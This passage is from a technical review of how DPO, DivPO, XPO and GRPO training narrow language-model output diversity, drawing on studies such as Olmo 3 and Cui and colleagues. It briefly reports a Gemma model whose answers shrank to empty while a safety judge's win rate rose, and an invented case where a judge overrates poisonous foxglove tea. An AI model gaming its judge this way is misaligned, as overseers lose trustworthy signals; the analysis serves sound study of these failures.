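The original model's percentages make it look somewhat more diverse than it is, because fewer than half its outputs were valid and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. Even so, DivPO does much better. Raising the original model's sampling temperature was not a good alternative because it sharply reduced quality.

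Every valid description got the same score, so the bands excluded none of them. The rule preferred the unusual people and rejected the common ones, even though a description of someone called Astrid was just as valid. This works for random names, but on a question with one best answer it would train the model away from that answer.

In the second experiment, responses differed in quality. The model listed five words for a story with a given title, and a reward model scored the list. With $\rho = 30\%$, DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than ordinary DPO, but its reward was 6.4% lower. Lanchantin and colleagues then had the original Llama model turn the words into one-paragraph stories. With $\rho = 10\%$, the stories contained 4% more distinct words than those based on ordinary DPO's lists, and their reward was 0.8% lower. With $\rho = 50\%$, they contained 30% more distinct words, but their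 reward fell below that of stories based on the untrained model's lists. Developers can therefore use $\rho$ to trade quality for variety, and the first few percent of variety reduce quality only slightly.

Researchers in other fields use similar rules. *PepALD* (2026) describes a model that generates ring-shaped peptides (short protein-like molecules) and trains on preference pairs over several rounds. Each round selects for variety among both winners and losers. Later rounds replace obviously bad losers with near misses and pair each winner with a loser of similar structure.

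### The same six answers under three rules

In an invented example, the prompt again asks for a present for a grandmother who gardens, and the model has written 50 answers containing six different ideas. One idea is a homemade tea of foxglove leaves. Foxglove is poisonous, but the judge misses this and rates the gift as charming.

| Answer | Score | Samples | Greedy selection | Lanchantin and colleagues, ρ = 20% | Qin and colleagues, three pairs |
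|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosebush | 4.5 | 25 | Preferred | | Preferred |
| Foxglove tea | 4.2 | 1 | | Preferred | Preferred |
| Day at a botanical garden | 4.0 | 6 | | | Preferred |
| Gloves | 3.5 | 5 | | | |
| Garden gnome | 2.3 | 10 | | Rejected | Rejected twice |
| Book about soil | 2.0 | 3 | Rejected | | Rejected |

For DivPO, the scores span 2.5 points, so each band is 0.5 wide. The upper band holds the rosebush, the tea and the day out, and the tea is the rarest. The lower band holds the gnome and the book, and the gnome is more common.

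The method from Qin and colleagues needs right and wrong answers, so this example counts a score of 3 or more as right. The first pick is random and is probably a rosebush, because 25 of the 37 right answers are rosebushes. If the day out is furthest from the rosebush in meaning, and the tea is further from both than the gloves are, the program adds the day out and the tea. Three random picks from the 37 would include the single tea answer only 8% of the time.

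Both diverse rules therefore train the model to suggest poison, while greedy selection does not, at least in this round. A rare answer with a high score might be a neglected good idea or a failure that the judge overrated, and neither rule distinguishes between them. The outlier filter might remove the tea, but only because it is unusual, so it would also remove an equally unusual good idea.

Now suppose the judge scores the tea 1.8, the lowest of the six. Greedy selection rejects it, so training directly makes it less likely. DivPO now prefers the day out and again rejects the gnome, the most common answer in the lower band, so the tea is not in the pair. DivPO would reject the tea only if its score were much lower, such as 1.0, leaving it alone in the lower band. A rule that concentrates on common faults can therefore leave a rare one for later rounds, even when the judge has scored it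 low.

Diverse selection among wrong answers should do better here because it is meant to include every kind of failure in the pool. In the GSM8K experiment with 50 samples, the full method also left the models' wrong answers more varied than ordinary training did, with a semantic diversity of 0.224 instead of 0.168. This could help overseers, since a sample of mistakes would show more kinds of mistake, but it could also mean that more kinds survive. Neither group planted a known rare failure to see whether its frequency rose or fell, and variety scores don't measure that.

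### Answers from other models

Another way to get varied pairs is to take them from outside the loop. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own answers with the static ones in UltraFeedback over two rounds of DPO. The same judge labelled both. The table shows the change in each model's win rate, in percentage points, corrected for answer length:

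| Model | Round 1, static answers | Round 1, own answers | Round 2 after static, static again | Round 2 after static, own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr 7B | +12.7 | +5.6 | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Llama 3, which had already been trained extensively, always learned more from its own answers than from the static ones. Phi-2, the weakest of the three on this benchmark by the end, got worse when trained on its own answers. Zephyr gained more from the static answers at first and more from its own afterwards. It reached 19% after two rounds on its own answers, but 33% after a round on static answers followed by a round on its own.

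Sun and colleagues propose that a model needs varied answers early on, to learn what the judge prefers, and high-quality answers later. To test this, they also trained Zephyr on answers written by Llama 3, which were better than the static ones but less varied. In the first round, the Llama 3 answers added 5.4 points and the static data added 12.7. In the second round, after a first round on static data, the Llama 3 answers added 8.6 points and more static data added 3.0. This reversal fits the proposal, but it comes from a single model, and the two datasets may differ in other ways.

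Their practical test for choosing the data takes little compute. A judge compares static answers with the model's own answers to the same prompts, and developers train on whichever set wins more often. The test compares quality and ignores variety, so its success is little evidence of whether variety was the reason. It also failed once. After Zephyr had trained on its own answers, the test favoured another round of the same, but static data would have added 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 from the model's own answers.

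The experiment shows that varied data can help a model learn, but win rates don't measure whether such data keeps the model's later answers varied.

### Picking pairs at random

Selecting pairs carefully takes time and sometimes brings no benefit. Oh and colleagues compared random pairs with pairs chosen by a rule designed to find the most informative ones. The rule selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs whose two responses differ most in the model's own implied reward. They tested models with up to 7 billion parameters, using several judges, including GPT-5.

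The rule didn't consistently improve win rate, and each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds instead of 9, about 20 times as long. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of 85% with random pairs and 66% with the rule. The rule mainly helped models that were prone to breaking down. Gemma 2B, trained against one safety judge, lost 9.6 points of accuracy on general benchmarks with random pairs and almost none with the rule. The results with random pairs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points over three runs, so the average mostly reflects occasional large losses.

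This result counts seriously against selecting by uncertainty, but not against selecting for variety, which Oh and colleagues did not test. Choosing pairs at random already reduces narrowing somewhat. It includes the middling answers that greedy selection discards, and in the idealized loop, the model concentrates more slowly when a judge chooses between two answers than when it chooses the best of many. Anyone proposing a complicated rule should therefore compare it with random pairs as well as with greedy selection.

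One of their runs shows how little any rule for choosing pairs can do about a bad judge. As Gemma 2B trained against the safety judge, its answers shrank from an average of 206 characters until, by step 500, all 16 test answers were empty. Meanwhile, the judge's win rate for the model rose above 70%. At step 100, only one of the 16 answers was empty. If the judge had already scored that answer highly, DivPO would probably have preferred it because empty answers were still unusual.

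### A bonus for unfamiliar answers

All of these rules choose among answers that some model has already written. If the best answer is very rare, it may never enter the pool. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that this can be a severe problem. They construct a case with only two possible answers, in which the starting model almost never gives the better one. Ordinary online DPO then has a substantial chance of staying well short of the optimum for at least

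$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

comparisons. With $\beta = 0.02$ that is 259 comparisons, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it is 134,000. A weak penalty allows the model to move far from where it started, but it can't move towards an answer it has never tried.

Their remedy, XPO, adds a term to the DPO loss:

$$\alpha \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}_i \mid x_i)$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is an answer that the reference model wrote to prompt $x_i$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. Training minimizes the loss, so this term makes the reference model's typical answers less likely, and their probability has to go to less familiar ones. If an unfamiliar answer turns out to be good, the model has found something new. If it turns out to be bad, the judge's verdict enters the data and the DPO term pushes the answer down again. XPO keeps the pairs from all earlier rounds for this purpose. Under certain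 assumptions, Xie and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons it needs no longer grows exponentially as $\beta$ shrinks.

The practical gains are less clear. After three rounds with Llama 3 8B, XPO had a win rate of 29.4% on a chat benchmark, compared with 27.3% for the same loop without the bonus. On GSM8K, it scored 76.0%, compared with 72.9%. But Xie and colleagues warn that chat win rates can differ by three or four points between runs with different random seeds, which is more than the 2.1-point gain on the chat benchmark. Li, Oh and Li (2025) repeated the comparison with a different judge in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. XPO scored about a point higher than plain DPO on a Mistral model and slightly lower on a Llama model.

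Li and colleagues also found a flaw in the theory behind two related bonuses. With the usual KL penalty, the bonuses as originally formulated have no effect on the best policy. However, the simplified terms that developers use, including the one in XPO, do favour unfamiliar answers. Li and colleagues then designed a family of bonuses that favour unfamiliar answers under other penalties too.

Their bonuses barely changed the variety of the text. The distinct score for two-word phrases was 0.270 with plain DPO and at most 0.274 with the bonuses. But when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 mathematics problems that it had failed to solve in two attempts, the bonuses raised the average share of test problems solved within 16 tries from 56.9% to between 61.9% and 62.8%. With Qin and colleagues' method, the text became more varied on MATH, but the model solved slightly fewer problems within 50 tries.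 Developers who want a model to find rare correct answers should measure that directly, because counting different phrases can fail to show whether the model got better or worse at it.

Exploration also changes which failures reach the judge. An unfamiliar answer may be harmful, and a bonus that makes it more common during training means a good judge can penalise it sooner, but a judge that overrates it can also reward it sooner. XPO also helps oversight by drawing one answer in every pair from the fixed reference model, so behaviours present at the start can keep reaching the judge after the newest model has almost stopped producing them.

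## Where the Olmo 3 models lost variety in post-training

A preference loop usually starts from a model that developers have already trained to answer questions, so the model may have lost variety before the first round. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023) was among the first papers to measure such a loss carefully. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarize Reddit posts. One version had only supervised fine-tuning on human-written summaries. Another then had reinforcement learning, with a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons and a KL penalty for moving away from the supervised version. Each version wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts.

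Reinforcement learning improved the summaries, even on news articles, which the model had not trained on. But the 16 summaries this model wrote of one post were much more alike than the supervised model's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no clear difference. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike. This did not happen when the same reward model picked the best of 16 supervised summaries, so the reward model alone doesn't explain it.

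The finding is less general than people often think. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between models trained to follow general instructions, and suspected that their measures work poorly on long answers. A stronger KL penalty also lowered diversity. In the idealized formula, a strong enough penalty keeps the model close to the more varied supervised version, so training was presumably far from the optimum. The comparison started from the supervised model, so it couldn't show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed.

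### Thirteen versions of one model

Measuring variety after each post-training step requires the intermediate models, which few developers release. The Allen Institute for AI released them for Olmo 3, along with the training data. Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, all trained from the same base model.

The Think models reason at length before they answer. They were first trained on about 2.3 million supervised examples written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then with DPO on about 200,000 pairs, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct models, which answer directly, went through the same three stages, but their supervised examples came from more sources, including several GPT models, and DPO used about 260,000 pairs. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement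 learning.

Each version wrote 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, which covered summaries, code, reasoning, instructions, stories and questions about contested values. The researchers removed the Think models' reasoning and measured only the final answers. This table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level:

| Models | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
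|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The −38 for Instruct is misleading because its supervised stage started from the supervised Think model, not the base model. Variety in that model had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and training on the broader data raised it to 62%. A narrowed model can therefore recover a good deal of variety, although Karouzos and colleagues note that retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects, regardless of the data.

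The averages also hide large differences between tasks. These are the semantic diversity scores for four of them:

| Task | Base | Instruct, supervised | Instruct, after DPO | Instruct, final | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.282 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.092 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.078 | 0.051 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 0.540 | 0.276 | 0.225 | 0.202 | 0.199 |
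| Contested values (PRISM) | 0.408 | 0.141 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.091 |

DPO removed most of the remaining variety from the Instruct model's news summaries but increased variety on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning then reduced variety on GSM8K by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level. A training stage can therefore change average variety only slightly while sharply reducing it on one task.

The 93% for RL-Zero is not strong evidence for skipping the earlier stages, because those models also improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first try, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A model that has hardly changed will naturally keep most of its variety. The kind of reward also made some difference. Models rewarded for following format instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety, and those rewarded for passing code tests kept 88%.

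Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning step was limiting the variety of the Think models' answers by making them answer without it. They conclude that this restored no variety and that the loss is in the model's weights. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final Think model's variety score doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The score also rose sharply on both sets of news articles. But the summaries got much worse, so some of the added variety was probably error.

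### Fewer ideas in more varied words

Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers in the base model to 1.8 in the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K it fell to about 1.3.

The loss of variety did not show up in a length-adjusted distinct n-gram score, which stayed level or rose. On stories, this score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 for the Think model, while its semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories dropped from 6.9 to about 2.6. Someone who read one story from each model would miss this drop and notice only an improvement, since a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

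Narrowing also makes repeated sampling less useful as a check. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think was already right 93% of the time. On TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, the same method lowered every model's accuracy because the most common answer was often the misconception. An overseer who draws 16 matching answers has weak evidence that the answer is right.

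### Losing wrong answers and losing right ones

Some of this loss is desirable, because it comes from making fewer different mistakes. To separate this quality control from genuine narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured semantic diversity twice, over all 16 answers ($D_a$) and over the correct ones only ($D_c$). The share of the loss that is genuine narrowing is

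$$\frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{trained}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{trained}}}$$

If diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 over all answers and from 0.22 to 0.10 over correct ones, 60% of the drop (0.12 of the 0.20) is a genuine loss of variety among correct answers, and the rest comes from removing errors.

| Task | Share that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 83% |
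| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

These shares are approximate. A prompt counts toward $D_c$ only if at least two of its 16 answers are correct, which probably excludes more hard prompts for the base model than for the trained ones. Sentence embeddings may also miss differences between programs. In a direct comparison of the structure of correct programs, Think scored 0.53 on HumanEval, while the base and RL-Zero models scored 0.89 on MBPP. The two figures come from different sets of problems, so they only suggest that the embeddings understate the narrowing in code.

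On GSM8K, the base model got about 8.5 of 16 answers right, and those correct answers had a Vendi score of 1.7, equivalent to 1.7 different answers. The trained models got about 15 right, with scores between 1.3 and 1.6. This comparison is more reliable because a larger set has more room for variety, yet the trained models' larger sets had less.

The split requires an answer checker, so it can't be made for stories or questions about contested values, where losing a legitimate answer may matter most.

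### Where the preference pairs came from

Other models wrote most of the answers in Olmo 3's DPO data. According to the developers' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the preferred answers generally came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, a model about fifty times smaller. The developers assumed that the larger model's answer was better and did not use a judge to compare the two. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post about the project, explains their intuition that a model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the quality of the preferred one.

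The Instruct data also included pairs ranked by a GPT model, and conversations whose last replies came from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 or from the two Qwen models. For the ranked pairs, the slides in RLHF Book's *from research to practice* describe deliberately including weak models in the pool and rejecting the worst response, which keeps the contrast within each pair large. Larger models tend to write longer answers, so the developers limited the length difference to 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn pairs.

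This undermines one of the explanations that Karouzos and colleagues offer. They suggest that DPO reduced Think's variety only slightly because, in a model that has already collapsed, both answers in a pair are close to the model's most likely answer and produce only a small update. That makes sense for pairs the model generated itself, but Qwen's answers did not grow more alike when Olmo's did. Think also had less variety left to lose, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because DPO removed about a tenth of what remained in Think and more than a third of what remained in Instruct. The two models were trained on different pairs, which may account for some of the gap.

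The Olmo study covers one pass of DPO, mostly on other models' answers, and Olmo's loss of variety could not feed back into the preference pairs. It therefore provides little evidence about whether, or how quickly, repeated training on self-generated preference data narrows a model. It does show that a model can lose much of its variety before such a loop begins. A developer who began a loop with the supervised Think model would start with 38% of the base model's variety.

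Reinforcement learning is the stage most like a preference loop because it uses the model's own answers. Its average effect on variety was small in all three branches, but the large loss of variety on GSM8K happened during this stage.

### Narrow teacher data

Think's largest loss came from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, preference pairs or KL penalty, so none of those can explain it. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the loss to the data, because two related teachers cover only a small part of what the base model could write. The comparison with Instruct fits this explanation, but the two data sets differ in more than their number of teachers.

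Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked models to continue "Once upon a time" and had a judge label eight attributes of each story, such as its location and the main character's name. Among Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, larger base models wrote more varied stories, but after the developers' post-training, larger models generally wrote less varied ones. The released models had gone through several kinds of training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of supervised data. In the researchers' own supervised training runs, however, variety was lower with more training examples and with a closer fit to the data.

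Their remedy is to put short labels, such as the topic, in front of documents during pretraining. In post-training, the model learns to write a response that fits a label but isn't trained on which label to choose, so its choice of subject stays as varied as it was after pretraining. On stories, a 2.5-billion-parameter model trained this way closed about 85% of the gap in variety with the base model.

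Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that fine-tuning on more supervised data can correct models that vary too little or too much. They divided the probability that two independent answers from a model match by the same probability for people. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as varied as the people it imitates, and a higher ratio means that it is less varied. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 human answers, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. In a test on programming problems, which measured how similar the programs were, two models started more varied than human programmers and two started less varied. Fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

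This is compatible with the results on stories, because supervised training moves a model toward the variety of its data. Human answers can increase a model's variety, while narrow teacher data reduces it. The effect of small data sets is less predictable. One model started close to the human level on an American survey, and early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

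Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the difference between the two matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. If the divergence is 0.01, the difference is at most 0.1. But a small difference is weak evidence that rare behaviours have survived. If a behaviour appears in one output in a thousand, two independent outputs both show it only once in a million pairs, so it could vanish and leave the matching probability practically unchanged.

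### Weak penalties and large majorities

The loss of variety during DPO and reinforcement learning needs other explanations. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that even perfect training on the usual objective would often produce a model with little variety. When the KL penalty has a weight of $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two otherwise equally likely answers about $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other. Replacing the usual reverse KL penalty with forward KL doesn't reliably preserve variety.

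Equally rewarded answers keep their original proportions at the optimum, so the theory explains why training adds no variety among them, but not why it reduces that variety.

To spread probability evenly over good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward of every answer $y$ that scores above a threshold to

$$R(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where $z$ is the most probable of those answers under the reference model. In the formula for the optimum, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ then cancels, so all the answers above the threshold become equally likely. The method improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate molecules. But if the judge wrongly puts a rare failure above the threshold, the optimum makes that failure as common as the best answer.

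Olmo's reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, so a different account fits it better. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to maximizing average reward. In their simplified model, the probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$ of two answers change during training according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

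where $a_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ minus the current average. Suppose two right answers have probabilities of 30% and 20%, and one wrong answer has the other 50%. Both right answers beat the average by the same amount, but the more common one gains faster because its advantage is multiplied by a larger probability. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 10%, the split between the right ones has gone from 60/40 to about 69/31.

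Training with an answer checker can therefore reduce the variety of right answers even if the checker rewards them all equally, which might explain part of the lost variety on GSM8K. The optimum with a KL penalty doesn't collapse the variety among equally rewarded answers, so Sinha and colleagues go too far in saying that collapse is inevitable with or without the penalty.

When raters disagree, training can also make the model give the majority's answer almost every time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, of which 80% of people prefer the first. The Bradley–Terry model represents this preference as a reward gap of $\log 4$. Dividing the gap by $\beta = 0.1$ and exponentiating gives odds of $4^{10}$ to 1, or about a million to one, so the trained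 model almost never gives the minority's answer.

Slocum and colleagues give variety its own weight, $\alpha$, separate from the weight $\beta$ that keeps the model near its reference. With $\alpha = 1$, the model keeps the 80/20 split, but that isn't always desirable. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the study's data, and much of that disagreement was probably error, which favouring the majority helps to remove. The best results came from a setting between the usual one and full proportionality. The suppression of minority preferences probably had little effect when Olmo trained on its main DPO pairs, because the larger Qwen model won every comparison and so there were no minority preferences to suppress.

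A suppressed view can also become hard to elicit. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models toward one side of questions about cultural values, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. The models came to favour that side even on new topics. They also got worse at answering from the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognize which answer matched it. Training on recognition alone restored much of the ability. Some versions that no longer picked the opposing answer in a multiple-choice test could still argue for it in their own words, so an overseer who used only that test would wrongly conclude that the view was gone.

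### A taste for familiar text

Human judges may also prefer typical wording. Skobelev and colleagues describe work by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators tend to favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would have the same bias.

This effect could build up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of $a \log \pi_0(y)$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $a$ sets how strongly the reward favors familiar text. Among equally good answers, the optimal model's probabilities are then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1 + a/\beta}$. With $a/\beta = 0.5$, a 60/40 split between two such answers becomes 65/35. If each round's model becomes the next reference, the exponent grows by 0.5 every round, and after ten rounds the split is 92/8.

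Human taste did not directly shape Olmo's main preference pairs, because nobody compared the two Qwen answers in each pair. In a preference loop with human judges, or with a reward model trained on their choices, the same bias would enter every round.

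## Entropy loss in reinforcement learning on reasoning

An answer checker gives every correct solution the same reward, regardless of how familiar its wording is. Models trained against one still lose variety, as Olmo 3 did on grade-school mathematics. Much of the research into the cause tracks policy entropy, the average uncertainty of the model's next-token distribution, because developers can log it at every training step with almost no extra computation.

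### Learning from groups of answers

The standard algorithm is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, usually 8 or 16, and the checker rewards each with 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training changes the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to that advantage.

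As in the preference loop, the model learns from comparisons among its own answers. GRPO uses the whole group of answers instead of only the best and worst, and it draws new answers after a few updates. A long run therefore amounts to many short rounds, often without a KL penalty.

GRPO limits individual steps through a rule called clipping. It stops raising a token's probability at 1.2 times the value it had when the model wrote the answer, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times that value. This leaves rare tokens less room to rise. A token at 50% can reach 60% before the limit applies, but a token at 1% can reach only 1.2%.

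### Accuracy rises while entropy falls

In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems without a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, a third of the way through training, the figures were 94% and 93%.

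Within each run, one equation with two fitted constants described the relationship:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here $R$ is accuracy on held-out problems and $H$ is policy entropy. The exponential of entropy is roughly the number of next tokens the model is choosing between, similar to the branching factor that Roe and colleagues measured. In the equation, each equal cut in the number of plausible tokens therefore comes with the same gain in accuracy. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, for example, accuracy is 30% when the model chooses evenly between two tokens and 50% when it is certain of the next token. Accuracy can't rise further after that, so Cui and colleagues treat $b - a$ as a ceiling that developers can predict in advance.

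After fitting the curve to the first 36 steps of training Qwen2.5 models, Cui and colleagues forecast the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. GRPO and two other algorithms followed the same curve. But this doesn't establish that a model must lose entropy to gain accuracy. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve would connect them even if neither affected the other. Cui and colleagues also say the pattern may not be universal, since groups that used other starting models, or data from outside the model, found that entropy changed differently.

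### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. It turns the logits $z_a$ into probabilities with the formula $\pi_a = e^{z_a}/\sum_b e^{z_b}$. Raising one logit makes that token more probable and all the others less so:

$$\frac{\partial \pi_b}{\partial z_a} = \pi_b\,(\mathbf{1}[a=b] - \pi_a)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. Entropy is $H = -\sum_b \pi_b \log \pi_b$. Its derivative is

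$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\sum_b \frac{\partial \pi_b}{\partial z_a}\,(\log \pi_b + 1) = -\pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)$$

The 1 disappears because the changes in probability add up to zero. If training changes every logit by a small amount $\Delta z_a$, the total change in entropy is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi_a\,(\log \pi_a + H)\,\Delta z_a = -\,\mathrm{Cov}(\log \pi_a,\ \Delta z_a)$$

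The last step follows because the average of $\log \pi_a$ is $-H$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability lies above the average. Training lowers entropy when it raises the logits of tokens that were already likely, and increases entropy when it raises the logits of unlikely tokens.

Take three possible tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, whose logarithms are −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00. Suppose each logit moves by a learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. If only the most likely token earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.8 and the advantages are 0.2, −0.8 and −0.8. Advantages average zero, so the covariance is just the average product:

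$$0.8(-0.22)(0.2) + 0.15(-1.90)(-0.8) + 0.05(-3.00)(-0.8) \approx 0.31$$

Entropy falls by about $0.31\eta$. If only the least likely token earns the reward, the advantages are −0.05, −0.05 and 0.95, the covariance is −0.12, and entropy rises by about $0.12\eta$.

Logit steps of this size come from the natural policy gradient, an idealized method. The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each step by the token's probability, so the same two cases give a fall of $0.078\eta$ and a rise of only $0.017\eta$. With this method, two tokens with equal rewards move by different amounts, an effect that Sinha and colleagues described for whole answers. In a real run, the unlikely token must be sampled before it can be rewarded, and eight samples miss it 66% of the time.

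When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout and its curve resembled the rate of entropy loss. The covariance was larger on easy problems, where the model's likely answers are usually right. That may help explain why Qin and colleagues saw variety fall most on easy problems in their preference loop, although they used DPO rather than GRPO.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, then tested a covariance estimate of this kind token by token on three models. Its correlation with the actual entropy changes was 0.05 at best. The error seems to come from pooling tokens across a whole batch rather than from the formula itself, because pooling mixes positions where the model had many reasonable choices with positions where it had only one. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, instead computed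 the covariance over the full vocabulary, comparing consecutive checkpoints, and predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases.

### Holding back a few tokens

Cui and colleagues found that the usual ways of keeping entropy up did not work well. Adding an entropy bonus to the training objective had little effect at a weight of 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't produce better accuracy than other methods. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model also kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy.

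They then looked at which tokens were responsible. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the average covariance per token was 0.003, but among the top 0.02% of tokens it was 5.65. They designed two methods that leave almost all tokens alone:

- **Clip-Cov** selects tokens with high covariance, at random and up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update.
- **KL-Cov** takes the tokens with the highest covariance, 0.2% of them for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion one. It penalizes changes to their probabilities relative to the model that wrote the answers.

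They compared these with clip-higher, an earlier method that raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28. Hao and colleagues explain that this helps because the upper limit mostly blocks rewards for unlikely tokens in right answers, and rewarding those tokens raises entropy. Loosening the lower limit reduces entropy, because it lets training make unlikely tokens in wrong answers even less likely.

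Cui and colleagues report these average accuracies on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American math competition, KL-Cov raised the larger model's accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8%. The model could therefore exceed the limit it reached under plain training. Both methods need only a few extra lines of code, and the training library verl documented them within a month in its *Recipe* (2025). However, Cui and colleagues found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the resulting accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed trade-off between the two.

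### Rewarded tokens and overconfidence

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy loss. A model mostly samples tokens to which it already assigns high probability. Training makes such a token even more likely when it appears in a right answer, which lowers the probability of the tokens the model didn't sample, whereas training on a wrong answer makes the token less likely and raises the probability of the alternatives.

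To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using only the tokens with positive advantages or only those with negative ones. They also tried many other variants. Each trained model answered every test question 64 times. The first two accuracy columns below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, and the last is for a test of following instructions, which the models did not train on.

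| Training | Final entropy | Accuracy, one answer | pass@64, mathematics | pass@64, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.4% | 68.4% | 80.5% |
| Plain GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% |
| Plain GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% | 70.4% |
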